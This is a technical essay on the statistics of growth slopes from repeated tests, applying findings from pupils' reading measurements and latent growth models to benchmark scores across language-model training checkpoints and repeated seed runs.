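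If the scores scatter around a pupil's trend line by 10 words, and the pupil takes one test a week, the standard error of the slope is 2.4 words per week after 6 tests, 1.1 after 10 and 0.6 after 15. Average third-graders in the United States gain about 0.8 words a week, according to the growth norms in Good, Powell-Smith and Dewey (2015), *Making Reliable and Stable Progress Decisions*. The standard error is larger than this average growth until the thirteenth test.

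Slope estimates are also imprecise for older pupils. Chung (2018), in *CBM progress monitoring in reading and foreign-language learning for secondary-school students*, reanalysed weekly tests from the study by Chung, Espin and Stevenson, which gave Dutch pupils two minutes to pick the missing words in a passage. The pupils gained about 0.2 correct choices per week, and their scores scattered around their fitted lines by 4.2 on average. With a scatter of 4, the standard error of the slope is 0.52 after 8 weeks and still about 0.3 after 12. It falls to half the typical weekly growth only after 26 weeks.

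Halving the scatter halves the standard error at any duration. Chung calls the differences between levels of scatter negligible by week 22, when they are below 0.10, but 0.10 is half of what these pupils gain in a week. Scatter also varied greatly between pupils, from 0.9 to 13.0, so an average figure would give some of them far too narrow a confidence interval.

Simulations show that estimating a slope well takes both good data and time. Christ, Zopluoglu and colleagues (2012), in *Curriculum-based measurement of oral reading*, simulated 6 to 20 weeks of tests with residual standard deviations between 5 and 20 words. They concluded that slopes could guide decisions only with least squares, very good data and at least 14 tests. Chung also summarises a later simulation by Christ's group, in which slopes became reliable and valid, when scatter was low, after 8 weeks with five or six tests a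 week, 10 weeks with three a week, or 13 weeks with three a month. These schedules total about 44, 30 and 9 tests, so extending testing from 8 to 13 weeks reduced the number of tests needed by about 35.

Trials with real pupils also support testing less often. *Curriculum-Based Measurement of Reading Growth* (2017) found that intermittent testing led to decisions as accurate as weekly testing did for 56 pupils with disabilities. A replication with 51 pupils, *Comparing Schedules of Progress Monitoring Using Curriculum-Based Measurement in Reading* (2020), found lower accuracy overall but still judged the intermittent schedules sufficient. In *Progress Monitoring in Reading*, January, Norman and colleagues (2018) followed 93 pupils for a school year and also considered testing less often than weekly viable.

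A slope estimated from too few tests can be too imprecise to be useful. Bulut and Cormier (2018), in *Validity Evidence for Progress Monitoring With Star Reading*, suggest that as few as five tests, four weeks apart, may be enough with Star Reading, a computerised test that adapts to the pupil. They base this on the standard error of a single score, which stayed at about 16 points however many tests a pupil took. But more tests wouldn't change the error of a single score, so its stability doesn't show that five tests are enough to estimate a slope. The slope from five such tests has a standard error of 0.18 points per day, slightly more than the 0.17 points per day that a typical third-grader gains.

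### Uneven tests and shared errors

Ardoin and Christ (2009), in *Curriculum-based measurement of oral reading*, identify differences in difficulty between test passages as a major source of error in pupils' growth slopes. They tested 68 pupils twice a week with three sets of passages. An experimental set gave the smallest standard errors, followed by the commercial sets AIMSweb and DIBELS.

A developer who rotates equivalent forms of a probe to keep questions out of the training text faces the same problem. If the difficulty of the forms varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scatter in the invented run rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the standard error of the ten-checkpoint slope from 0.165 to 0.275.

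*Technical Features of Slopes for Curriculum-Based Measures of Secondary Writing*, by Romig and Olsen, shows that a series of tests can measure growth very poorly. Once a week for 11 weeks, 89 eighth-graders spent seven minutes continuing a story from a given opening line. Assistants scored the stories on four measures, including the number of words and correct word sequences. Pupils' slopes from odd weeks correlated only 0.01 to 0.31 with their slopes from even weeks. For the number of words, the standard error of a pupil's slope fell from about 12 words per week after three weeks to 2.4 after 11, but the average slope was −0.6 words per week. None of the four measures detected growth.

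Romig and Olsen found that slopes from the first eight weeks correlated at about 0.70 with slopes from all 11, which they consider acceptable reliability. But the two slopes share eight weeks of scores, which inflates the correlation. If all the pupils had the same true slope and differed only by independent errors, the correlation would still be √(42/110), or 0.62, where 42 and 110 are the sums of the weeks' squared distances from their mean for 8 and 11 weeks. A developer who checks an early slope against the slope of the whole run will get a correlation inflated in the same way.

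The finding of no growth also needs care. The test of the average slope appears to use the standard error of a single pupil's slope. The average of 89 slopes has a standard error of about 0.35, which would make the declines in two of the four measures significant. But that figure understates the uncertainty, because every pupil had the same opening line in a given week, and a dull one could lower all the scores together. Averaging over more pupils doesn't remove this error. The pupils also knew that the stories didn't count towards anything, so their effort may have faded.

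Good and colleagues, whose organisation publishes DIBELS, propose replacing slopes with a comparison of levels. They compare the median of a pupil's last three scores with the levels of pupils who started the year at the same point. In one example, the two methods led to opposite conclusions about a pupil. The slope of 0.60 words per week was below typical, but the recent median of 61 words was above typical. The pupil had started at 41 words, so the rise to 61 over 22 weeks averaged 0.91 words per week.

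They report reliabilities of about 0.95 for the recent level and at most 0.60 for the slope. But the 0.95 is a between-pupil reliability, which does not show how well the method measures progress. The comparison also relies heavily on the test at the start of the year, which exposes it to regression to the mean.

### When neighbouring checkpoints share their errors

The standard errors so far assume that errors at successive checkpoints are unrelated. Checkpoint noise can break this assumption, because a fault such as badly formatted answers may last for several checkpoints.

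Suppose that errors one interval apart have a correlation of 0.5, and that the correlation halves with each additional interval. The table shows the standard error of the slope in the invented run under this assumption, in points per interval, with the total scatter still at 1.5 points.

| Checkpoints | Independent errors | Correlated errors, ordinary least squares | Correlated errors, generalized least squares |
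|---|---|---|---|
| 10 over 9 intervals | 0.165 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| 19 over 9 intervals | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.217 |
| 20 over 19 intervals | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

If each extra checkpoint mostly repeats the errors of its neighbours, going from 10 checkpoints to 19 over the same stretch of training barely improves the slope estimate. Training for longer still helps. In practice, part of the scatter is response-sampling noise, which is independent at each checkpoint, so denser testing helps somewhat.

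The standard error formula for ordinary least squares does not account for the correlation between errors. With one checkpoint per interval, the true standard error is about 1.7 times what ordinary software reports. In a long series, the whole discrepancy comes from treating each score as independent evidence. In a short series, correlated errors also make the fitted line follow the scores too closely, so the scatter looks smaller than it is.

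Generalized least squares accounts for the correlation between errors when fitting the slope. For errors of this kind, it subtracts half of the previous score from each score, does the same with the times, and fits the slope to the results, with a small adjustment for the first checkpoint. The table shows that the slope estimate becomes only slightly more precise, so the main benefit is a more accurate standard error.

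The method requires the developer to know the correlation between errors, which is hard to estimate from a short series. When the true correlation is 0.5, the correlation estimated from the residuals of ten checkpoints averages only about 0.1, because the fitted line absorbs much of the shared error. Earlier, longer runs of the same kind give a better estimate if they have the same checkpoint spacing.

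### One bad checkpoint

Sometimes a single score is far off, for example because a bug in the test software marked correct answers as wrong. How much this changes an ordinary least-squares slope depends on where the checkpoint falls in the run. If the last of ten checkpoints scores 10 points too low, the slope of the invented run falls by 0.55, from 0.30 to −0.25. The same error at the fifth or sixth checkpoint changes the slope by only 0.06.

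The Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of checkpoints, is much less sensitive. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and only nine of those pairs include the last checkpoint. If the other nine checkpoints lay exactly on the trend, the median would stay at 0.30. With ordinary noise it would fall a little. The median can withstand two bad checkpoints out of ten, because 28 of the 45 pairs are unaffected, but three would leave only 21, which is less than half.

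Bulut and Cormier compared the methods by simulating 10,000 pupils for each combination of number of tests (5 to 12) and outlier size. Without outliers, the Theil–Sen slope was about as accurate as ordinary least squares. A large outlier in the last test biased the least-squares slope but barely affected the Theil–Sen slope. With fewer than eight tests, Theil–Sen also did better than the Huber M-estimator, which modifies least squares to give large residuals less weight.

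A robust slope should not replace inspecting the bad checkpoint. If the last score is low because the model has lost a skill, the median will discount the checkpoint that the developer most needs to see. When the two slopes differ noticeably, the developer can rerun the probe on that checkpoint and read some of its answers. The median also does not help against persistent errors, since a fault that lasts for three checkpoints may be enough to move it.

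### Growth that speeds up or slows down

A straight line gives the average rate of growth, which can be misleading if the rate changes. Some changes happen at a known point in training, such as when the learning rate begins to fall or a new mixture of training text begins, so the developer can fit separate slopes before and after. These slopes are less precise. Splitting 20 checkpoints in half raises the standard error from 0.058 for the single slope to 0.165 for each of the two.

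If the developer doesn't know when the rate might change, a local linear trend lets it drift throughout the run. This is a state space model, the kind behind Hunter's coefficient kappa, with a slope that can itself change:

score now = level now + error

level now = previous level + previous slope

slope now = previous slope + disturbance

Many versions also add a disturbance to the level. The Kalman filter estimates such a model one checkpoint at a time. It predicts the next score from the current level and slope, compares the prediction with the actual score, and shifts each estimate by a fraction of the difference. These fractions are larger when scores are more precise and the slope changes more quickly.

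Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the slope's disturbances a standard deviation of 0.05 points per interval. Once the filter has settled, it adjusts its estimate of the level by 23% of the difference between each score and its prediction, and its estimate of the slope by 3%. If it predicts a score of 45 and the checkpoint scores 47, its estimate of the level becomes 45.5, and a slope estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.36. A single score above its prediction therefore raises the slope estimate only slightly, but several in a row raise it steadily.

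This flexibility makes old checkpoints less informative about the current slope. In this example, the standard error of the current slope never falls below about 0.14, however long the run, which is roughly what a straight line through the latest 11 checkpoints would give. The current rate of improvement is therefore less certain than the average rate over the whole run. A smoother, which also uses later scores, gives better estimates of the slope at earlier checkpoints but can't improve the latest estimate.

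The hardest part is choosing the size of the disturbances. If the developer sets it too high, the estimated slope will follow the noise, and if it is too low, the estimate will be slow to reflect a stall. The scores often aren't enough to determine the right size. Several consecutive scores above a fitted straight line could mean either that growth sped up for a while or that the errors are correlated, and the predictions from these two explanations differ only later in the run.

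### Keeping each question's history together

The standard error from the residuals does not include item-sampling error, the chance that a different set of 500 questions would have shown faster or slower growth. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to bootstrap, creating many simulated probes by drawing questions at random from the real one.

The developer can find the standard error of a growth slope by resampling the questions. They first make a table with a row for each question and a column for each checkpoint. They then draw 500 rows at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all, and keep each drawn row's results at every checkpoint. They calculate the checkpoint scores and slope from the drawn rows and repeat the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting slopes is the standard error. If several questions share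 a passage, the developer should draw them together.

Redrawing the questions separately for each checkpoint is a mistake because it adds variation from easy and hard questions moving in and out of the probe. If a model gives the same answers at every checkpoint and gets half of them right, its slope is zero for any selection of these questions. But if the developer redraws the questions at every checkpoint, each resampled score will vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the slope over ten checkpoints will have a standard error of 0.25 points per checkpoint. Drawing each question together with its answers from every checkpoint gives the correct standard error of zero.

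Ordinary least squares doesn't require resampling, because the slope of the average score equals the average of the slopes of the individual questions. The developer can fit a line to each question's results and divide the standard deviation of the 500 slopes by √500 to get the standard error. If the question slopes have a standard deviation of 4 points per interval, the standard error is 0.18 points per interval. This method doesn't work for the Theil–Sen slope, which does require resampling.

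Neither version captures a swing that affects all the questions at once, and neither does the paired standard error for two checkpoints. A standard error based on the residuals reflects such a swing but not item-sampling error. Response-sampling noise contributes to both kinds of standard error, so adding them would count it twice. A developer who reports only the larger one should say which source of error it leaves out.

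### Steps, tokens and doublings

Before fitting a line, the developer has to choose whether to measure training time in steps, tokens or compute. Steps and tokens give trends of the same shape only if every step processes the same number of tokens. If the developer doubles the batch size halfway through, a model that gains steadily per token will seem to improve twice as fast per step from then on. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens within one run because the model size stays the same, though longer documents can make each token require more compute.

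Using the logarithm of tokens as the axis changes the growth curve much more. On that axis, constant growth means the same gain each time the training text doubles. In this invented example, the model gains 3 points with each doubling.

| Tokens (billions) | Score | Gain per 100 billion tokens since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | |
| 200 | 43 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 46 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 49 | 0.75 |
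| 1,600 | 52 | 0.375 |

The score rises by the same amount each time the number of training tokens doubles, but the gain per token falls to an eighth of its initial rate. A straight line fitted to the token count gives an average gain of 0.73 points per 100 billion tokens and predicts a score of about 65 at 3,200 billion. A line fitted to the logarithm of the token count predicts 55.

The choice of time axis also affects how much each checkpoint influences the slope. When time is measured in tokens, the last of the five checkpoints in the table contributes 65% of the sum of squared distances from the mean time, so an error in its score would strongly affect the slope. A logarithmic axis can instead give too much weight to early checkpoints. In the public Pythia checkpoints, there are nine doublings from step 1 to step 512 and only about eight from there to step 143,000, so more than half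 of the logarithmic time span covers the first 512 steps, when the model can do almost nothing. On a linear axis, the checkpoints from that period practically coincide. Step 0 can't be placed on a logarithmic axis, so the developer must leave it out or shift it.

A short, noisy series rarely shows whether a linear or a logarithmic time axis is right. Chung fitted each pupil's scores with a straight line in time and with a curve based on the logarithm of time. The average scatter was 4.21 around the lines and 4.23 around the curves, so the two fitted individual pupils about equally well, although the curve had fitted better in a model of the whole group. A developer with one run has a similar problem and should choose the axis to fit the purpose. Growth per token is useful for deciding whether another 100 billion tokens are worth their cost, while growth per doubling of tokens is often more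 nearly constant over a whole run. Either way, the result should include the unit, because "0.3 points" alone doesn't give a rate.

### Choosing the start and end after seeing the curve

A developer who looks at a curve before choosing where the line starts and ends will be tempted to start at a low point and finish at a high one, which biases the slope upward. Suppose a run of 20 checkpoints is flat, with independent errors of 1.5 points. On average, the lowest of the first five scores will be 1.7 points below the true level, and the highest of the last five will be 1.7 points above it. A line between them rises 3.5 points over about 15 intervals, a slope of 0.23, which is more than three quarters of the invented run's real growth. A least-squares line through all the checkpoints from one to the other would be less biased, because the chosen endpoints have less influence, but it would still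 tend to rise.

The usual standard error does not cover this bias because it assumes the developer would use the same window every time, whereas here the window depends on the errors. The same problem arises when a developer keeps extending a run until the slope becomes significant, or starts the line at the dip that prompted a change in the training text.

Even one checkpoint can change the estimated slope considerably. On one of Romig and Olsen's measures, correct minus incorrect word sequences, the class averaged 105 in the first week and between 83 and 105 afterwards. A line fitted to all 11 weekly averages falls by 0.84 per week, but without the first week it falls by 0.28. There may be a good reason to leave that week out, since pupils might try harder when a task is new. But the same reason would have applied if the first week had been unusually low, and an analyst would have been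 less tempted to use it.

It is safest to set the window from the training schedule before looking at the scores, for example from the end of the learning-rate warm-up to the start of the learning rate's final decline. A developer who has already seen the curve can recalculate the slope for every reasonable start and end point and report the range. Checkpoints the run has not yet produced offer a cleaner test, because errors in their scores can't have influenced the choice of window.

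## Comparing growth slopes across several training runs

When a developer trains several models with the same recipe but different random seeds, the lines fitted to their scores will have different slopes. With ten checkpoints per run, each slope in the invented example has a standard error of 0.165 points per interval, while the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1. Most of the observed variation in slope would therefore be noise. The developer can use a growth model to estimate how much of the variation is real, and then use that result to improve the slope estimate for each run.

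### One model for all the runs

The model gives every run its own line:

score of run i at time t = start of run i + slope of run i × t + error

A mixed-effects model treats the runs' starts and slopes as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the shape of that distribution from the scores. It has six parameters: the mean and variance of the starts, the mean and variance of the slopes, the covariance between starts and slopes, and the variance of the errors. Statisticians call it "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (the means) with random effects (each run's departures from the means). Psychologists often call it a latent growth model because nobody observes a run's true start or slope directly. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, point out that the two versions are algebraically identical.

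Information about the slopes comes from how the runs spread out over time. Hertzog, von Oertzen and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the Power of Latent Growth Curve Models to Detect Individual Differences*, derive the variance of the scores across individuals at time t, which for training runs is

V(start) + t² × V(slope) + 2t × covariance + V(error)

Suppose the true starting scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to the slopes. The standard deviation of the true scores then grows to 5.4 points after 50 intervals but only to 2.2 after nine, so ten checkpoints provide little evidence about how much the slopes differ.

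### Growth rate reliability

John Willett, who had defended difference scores in 1983, proposed a reliability coefficient for slopes in 1989. Rast and Hofer (2014), in *Longitudinal Design Considerations to Optimize Power to Detect Variances and Covariances*, give it as

growth rate reliability = V(slope) / [V(slope) + V(error) / sum of (t − mean t)²]

The last term is the squared standard error of a single run's slope. The coefficient is therefore the share of variance in fitted slopes that comes from true differences among runs. The table shows its value in the invented example, where V(slope) is 0.01 and V(error) is 2.25.

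| Checkpoints tested | Sum of squared time distances | Standard error of one slope | Growth rate reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last of 10 | 40.5 | 0.236 | 0.15 |
| 10 over 9 intervals | 82.5 | 0.165 | 0.27 |
| 19 over 9 intervals | 142.5 | 0.126 | 0.39 |
| 20 over 19 intervals | 665 | 0.058 | 0.75 |

With only two checkpoints, the coefficient equals the reliability of a difference score. As with the standard error, measuring over a longer stretch of training improves the coefficient much more than testing more often within the same stretch.

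Growth rate reliability, like the reliability of a difference score, is zero if all runs grow at the same rate. It would still be zero with 200 checkpoints, even though the standard error of each slope would be only 0.002. With 20 checkpoints, reliability would fall from 0.75 to 0.03 if the true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Willett himself warned that growth rate reliability mixes the precision of the measurements with the differences among individuals, which are unrelated.

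### Pulling each slope toward the average

Suppose the average slope across runs is 0.30 and one run has a fitted slope of 0.60 after ten checkpoints. A mixed-effects model allows for regression to the mean by shrinkage, which moves each slope toward the average. If a run's level gives no clue to its slope,

shrunken slope = average slope + growth rate reliability × (fitted slope − average slope)

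With 10 checkpoints, the run keeps 27% of its lead, for a slope of 0.38. With 20, it would keep 75%, for a slope of 0.52.

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error), in points per interval, for three ways to estimate a run's slope in the invented example. It assumes that the developer knows the average slope and the variances.

| Estimate of a run's slope | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
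|---|---|---|
| The run's own fitted slope | 0.165 | 0.058 |
| The average slope of all runs | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| The shrunken slope | 0.086 | 0.050 |

With ten checkpoints, the average slope across runs is a better estimate of a run's slope than the line fitted to that run's own scores, and shrinkage is better than both. With 20 checkpoints, the fitted line is already good, and shrinkage improves it only a little.

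These are averages over many runs, and shrinkage can give a badly wrong estimate for a single run that truly differs from the rest. Suppose one run has stalled, so its true slope is zero. With ten checkpoints, its fitted slope will average zero, but its shrunken slope will average 0.22, nearly three quarters of normal growth. A true slope of zero is three standard deviations below the mean of the model's normal distribution, so shrinkage removes most of the shortfall as if it were noise.

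Real runs do go wrong in this way. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models repeatedly with different seeds and looked for runs whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean for models of that size. They found two, both with 410 million parameters, and these were the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. Their rule could easily miss bad runs, because a bad run also increases the standard deviation. Among ten runs, at most one can be more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same task.

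A stalled run distorts a growth model similarly. If one of the ten runs in the invented example has stalled, the variance of the true slopes rises from 0.010 to about 0.018. With ten checkpoints, the stalled run's shrunken slope is about 0.16, more than half of normal growth. The model also retains 40% of the nine ordinary runs' fitted departures from the average instead of 27%, which leaves more noise in their slopes. A developer can guard against this by plotting the unshrunken slopes beside the shrunken ones and checking the loss curve of any run that stands out. Replacing the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values also helps, because the model then shrinks extreme slopes less.

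### When runs start at similar levels

Growth rate reliability ignores how much the runs differ at the start. Brandmaier and colleagues show that these differences affect how much the data reveal about the slopes. They replace the squared standard error in Willett's formula with a quantity they call effective error. With time counted from the first checkpoint,

effective error = V(error) / [sum of t² − h × (sum of t)²]

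h = 1 / [number of checkpoints + V(error)/V(start)]

effective curve reliability = V(slope) / [V(slope) + effective error]

If every run starts at the same known level, every later score gives information about the slope alone. If the starting levels differ widely, the model must estimate each run's start from the same few scores, which leaves less information for estimating the slope. The table shows this effect for ten checkpoints in the invented example.

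| Standard deviation of the starts | Effective curve reliability | Growth rate reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 1 point | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2 points | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10 points | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two indices agree when differences in starting level are large compared with the error. They also agree when the developer counts time from the middle of the series, because the times then sum to zero and the term with h disappears. Brandmaier and colleagues write that the indices are also equal when starting levels don't differ, but this conflicts with their formula, which gives the largest gap in that case. In their simulations, the indices converge only as the differences in starting level grow.

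Growth rate reliability and effective curve reliability each predict the power of a different test for whether slopes differ, where power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Growth rate reliability predicts the power of the Wald test, which divides the estimated slope variance by its standard error. When starting levels and slopes are unrelated, effective curve reliability predicts the power of the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well models with and without slope differences fit the data.

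The reliability index used can affect the choice of testing schedule. Brandmaier and colleagues compare ways to space five measurements over four years for 100 people whose starting levels differ only moderately. Growth rate reliability is 0.19 whether three of the measurements are crowded into the first year or the last. The late schedule has higher effective curve reliability (0.33 versus 0.28) and gives the likelihood-ratio test more power (63% versus 51%), because the common starting level already provides some information about the beginning of each line.

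Training runs can benefit greatly from this only if scores grow in a straight line from the starting point. At step 0, every model answers at random and scores about the same, but Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to give non-random answers only around step 1,000. A line that begins at chance level at step 0 would misrepresent that flat stretch. If the developer starts the line later, the runs will already have separated somewhat.

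In the human studies that Brandmaier and colleagues examined, the choice of index made little difference on average, with a median of 0.36 for growth rate reliability and 0.40 for effective curve reliability. Effective error is worth reporting alongside either index because it doesn't depend on how much the slopes vary. In another of their examples, two studies have the same effective curve reliability, 0.246, but effective errors of 9.2 and 15.3. The less precise study is equally reliable only because its participants differ more in how fast they change.

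### How many runs it takes to detect differences

Hertzog and colleagues simulated studies of ageing with 100 to 1,000 people. They concluded that the power to detect differences in slope is low to moderate unless error is small, the sample is large and there are more than four measurement occasions. They related power to growth curve reliability, which is the share of variance in scores at one occasion that comes from the growth lines rather than error. Despite its name, it describes how well a test separates people at one occasion.

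Rast and Hofer objected that the simulated slopes varied unusually little compared with the error, and that the occasions were nearly always two years apart, so the simulations couldn't separate the effect of more occasions from that of a longer study. In the simulated studies with a growth curve reliability of 0.91, growth rate reliability ranged from 0 to 0.36 with four occasions and from 0 to 0.90 with ten. Likewise, the invented probe has a reliability of 0.98 across finished models but only 0.27 for slopes over ten checkpoints.

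Rast and Hofer based their simulations on 35 variables from nine long-term studies of cognition, physical functioning and mental health. They varied study length and the number of measurement occasions separately and calculated how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting that slopes differ.

| Duration | Three occasions | Four occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,320 people | 860 people |
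| 7 years | 410 people | 280 people |

Adding a fourth occasion reduced the required sample by about a third, while adding two years reduced it by more than two thirds. The required sample also depended on how the occasions were spaced. To detect a correlation of 0.5 between the slopes of two abilities with four occasions over ten years, a study needed 190 people if the occasions came in pairs at the beginning and end, 320 if evenly spaced, and more than 380 if two fell close together in the middle.

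Across the studies, one curve closely fitted the sample size needed for 80% power with the Wald test:

number of people = 13.48 × (growth rate reliability)^−2.266

For training runs like those in the invented example, this gives about 260 runs with 10 checkpoints each, 26 with 20 checkpoints, or nearly 1,000 with only the first and last of ten checkpoints.

The steep curve has a simple explanation. The standard error of the variance among N fitted slopes is about √(2/(N − 1)) times that variance. Growth rate reliability is the true part of the same variance, so the estimated slope variance is typically about

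growth rate reliability × √((N − 1)/2)

standard errors above zero. For 80% power this has to be about 2.8. Halving the reliability therefore roughly quadruples the number of runs required. The approximation gives about 220 runs for 10 checkpoints and 29 for 20, close to the simulated values.

### More questions or more checkpoints

A developer can make each score more precise by adding questions to the probe, but this may do little for the slopes. Von Oertzen, Hertzog and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of multiple indicators on the power to detect inter-individual differences*, divide the scatter around a growth line into two parts. One part is measurement error, which differs from test to test on the same occasion. The other is a temporary departure from the line that affects every test on that occasion, like checkpoint noise in a training run. With K equally good tests per occasion,

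V(error) = V(temporary departure) + V(measurement error) / K

Adding tests reduces only the second term. In one simulation with 200 people and three tests per occasion, measurement errors with a variance of 61 and no temporary departures gave a power of 56%. Measurement errors with a variance of just 1 and temporary departures with a variance of 20 gave almost the same power, 57.5%. (The published table has the headings for the two sources the wrong way round.)

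Suppose the hypothetical run's error variance of 2.25 consists of 1.25 from response sampling and 1.00 from checkpoint noise that moves all the questions together. The table shows the effect of adding questions or following the runs for longer. The reliability of a single score is calculated across similar models whose trends differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. It counts a checkpoint's temporary departure from its run's trend as part of that checkpoint's true quality.

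| Design | Reliability of one score | Growth rate reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 checkpoints, 500 questions | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 10 checkpoints, 2,000 questions | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 10 checkpoints, unlimited questions | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 20 checkpoints, 500 questions | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Even measuring every checkpoint without error would leave the reliability of the growth rate below 0.5, because the checkpoints themselves scatter around the trend. Testing 19 checkpoints over the same span of training with 500 questions each would give a reliability of 0.39, the same as testing 10 checkpoints with 2,000 questions each, and would need about half as many answers. This assumes that the noise at neighbouring checkpoints is independent. Shryane (2021), in *Reliability in latent growth curve models*, similarly concludes from data on memory in older adults that using several measures at each time can improve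 the reliability of a single point without necessarily improving that of the slope.

Adding tests works well when temporary departures are negligible. Von Oertzen and colleagues calculate that, in that case, five tests on each of four occasions give the same power as one test on each of 31 occasions over the same period. A developer should therefore find out how much of the scatter is checkpoint noise before lengthening the probe.

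### The reliability of slopes in a classroom reading test

So far we have treated the variances as known, but in practice researchers must estimate them. *Multilevel and empirical reliability estimates of learning growth* compares two ways to estimate the reliability of slopes. Multilevel reliability divides the slope variance estimated by a growth model by the variance of least-squares slopes fitted separately for each pupil. Empirical reliability applies to the shrunken slopes, and researchers calculate it from the slope variance and the average squared standard error of those slopes.

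In simulations with 125 to 1,000 pupils, both methods generally came close to the true reliability. The main exception was very noisy data with only eight measurements per pupil. In that case, empirical reliability was far too high, and adding pupils didn't correct it. Even with very precise tests, the true reliability of the slopes exceeded 0.70 with 20 measurements per pupil but not with eight.

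The researchers then applied both methods to quop-L2, a computerised reading test that 4,970 second-graders took eight times during a school year.

| | Starting level | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel reliability | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Empirical reliability | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The test's internal consistency was about 0.75 on each occasion, and its reliability for starting level was higher, but more than half of the variance in slopes was noise. Shrinkage made the slopes only slightly more reliable. When every pupil has the same schedule and error variance, shrinkage moves all the slopes toward one average by the same proportion, which makes them more accurate but doesn't change their order. The small gain in reliability probably comes from other information in the model, such as the correlation of −0.55 between starting level and slope.

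### With three to ten runs

The smallest sample in those simulations was 125 pupils, but machine-learning researchers usually have three to ten runs of a recipe. With so few runs, the estimate of the slope variance is very uncertain.

A simple estimate of the variance of the true slopes is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part expected from error. This estimate can be negative by chance, in which case software typically reports zero. The table shows how often the estimate would be negative in the invented example, even if the developer knew the error variance exactly. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the true slopes if the developer measured every slope perfectly and observed a standard deviation of 0.1.

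| Runs | Zero estimate with 10 checkpoints | Zero estimate with 20 checkpoints | Interval with perfect slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 22% | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| 5 | 43% | 9% | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| 10 | 32% | 1% | 0.07 to 0.18 |

With three runs and ten checkpoints, the model would estimate no difference between the runs' slopes about half the time, and would then shrink every slope completely to the average. At other times it would overestimate the differences and shrink the slopes too little. More checkpoints make zero estimates less common, but the last column shows a limit that only more runs can overcome. Even if the slopes were measured without error, three runs would leave the largest plausible standard deviation about 12 times the smallest.

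Growth rate reliability is uncertain when calculated from only a few runs, so developers shouldn't use it to decide how much to trust a slope. Reporting each run's fitted slope with its own standard error is safer. A developer who wants to shrink the slopes toward their average can estimate the slope variance from a larger set of similar runs, or try several plausible variances and see whether the conclusion changes.

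A recipe's average slope is easier to estimate. With five runs of 20 checkpoints each, its standard error is 0.05 points per interval, and the standard error of the difference between two such recipes is 0.07. Most of this error comes from real differences among the five runs, so only adding more runs can reduce it much, as with a recipe's average score.

### Public suites of repeated runs

Repeated training runs are expensive, so researchers have few to compare. The *Pythia* paper (2023) estimates that training with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. *Signal and Noise* also describes variation between seeds as too expensive to estimate for large models.

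The PolyPythias are among the most useful public suites for studying growth. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the existing five, making ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. An earlier public suite has five runs of GPT-2 at each of two sizes, but *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used only four at each size because one run had a known fault. Researchers have also trained ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but van der Wal and colleagues report that its checkpoints are not public. *DataDecide* (2025) used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours and released models that differ in training text, size, starting weights and data order.

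There appears to be no published mixed-effects or latent growth model of capability scores in any of these suites. Van der Wal and colleagues instead report the median and the middle half of the scores at each checkpoint. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn a grammatical construction, reports the gap between the highest and lowest learning scores among three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap was 0.02, and a tenth of the gaps exceeded 0.16. These figures compare levels at a given point, but runs at the same level can be growing at different rates.

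Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained GPT-2 five times and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They measured how well each model predicted a million tokens and fitted a separate smooth curve to every token in every run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. The point at which the models learned a token also correlated at 0.84 between runs. But these results compare tokens, which vary widely in difficulty, so they don't show how much growth rates differ between whole runs.

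Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Trott measured how strongly a model's attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, focuses on the immediately preceding token. Larger models developed this pattern earlier and more steeply. A single smooth curve for all the runs explained 95% of the variance. Most of that variance comes from growth the runs share, so the close fit doesn't show how much their slopes differ. The measure also describes a model's internal workings, not its score on a task.

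*Language acquisition* (2023) tests 48 small GPT-2 models, trained with different seeds, on 96 linguistic tasks every 100 steps. It examines the order in which the models learn the tasks, which correlated at 0.74 between models. With 48 well-measured slopes, the standard error of the slope variance would be about 21% of the variance itself, compared with 47% for ten runs and 100% for three.

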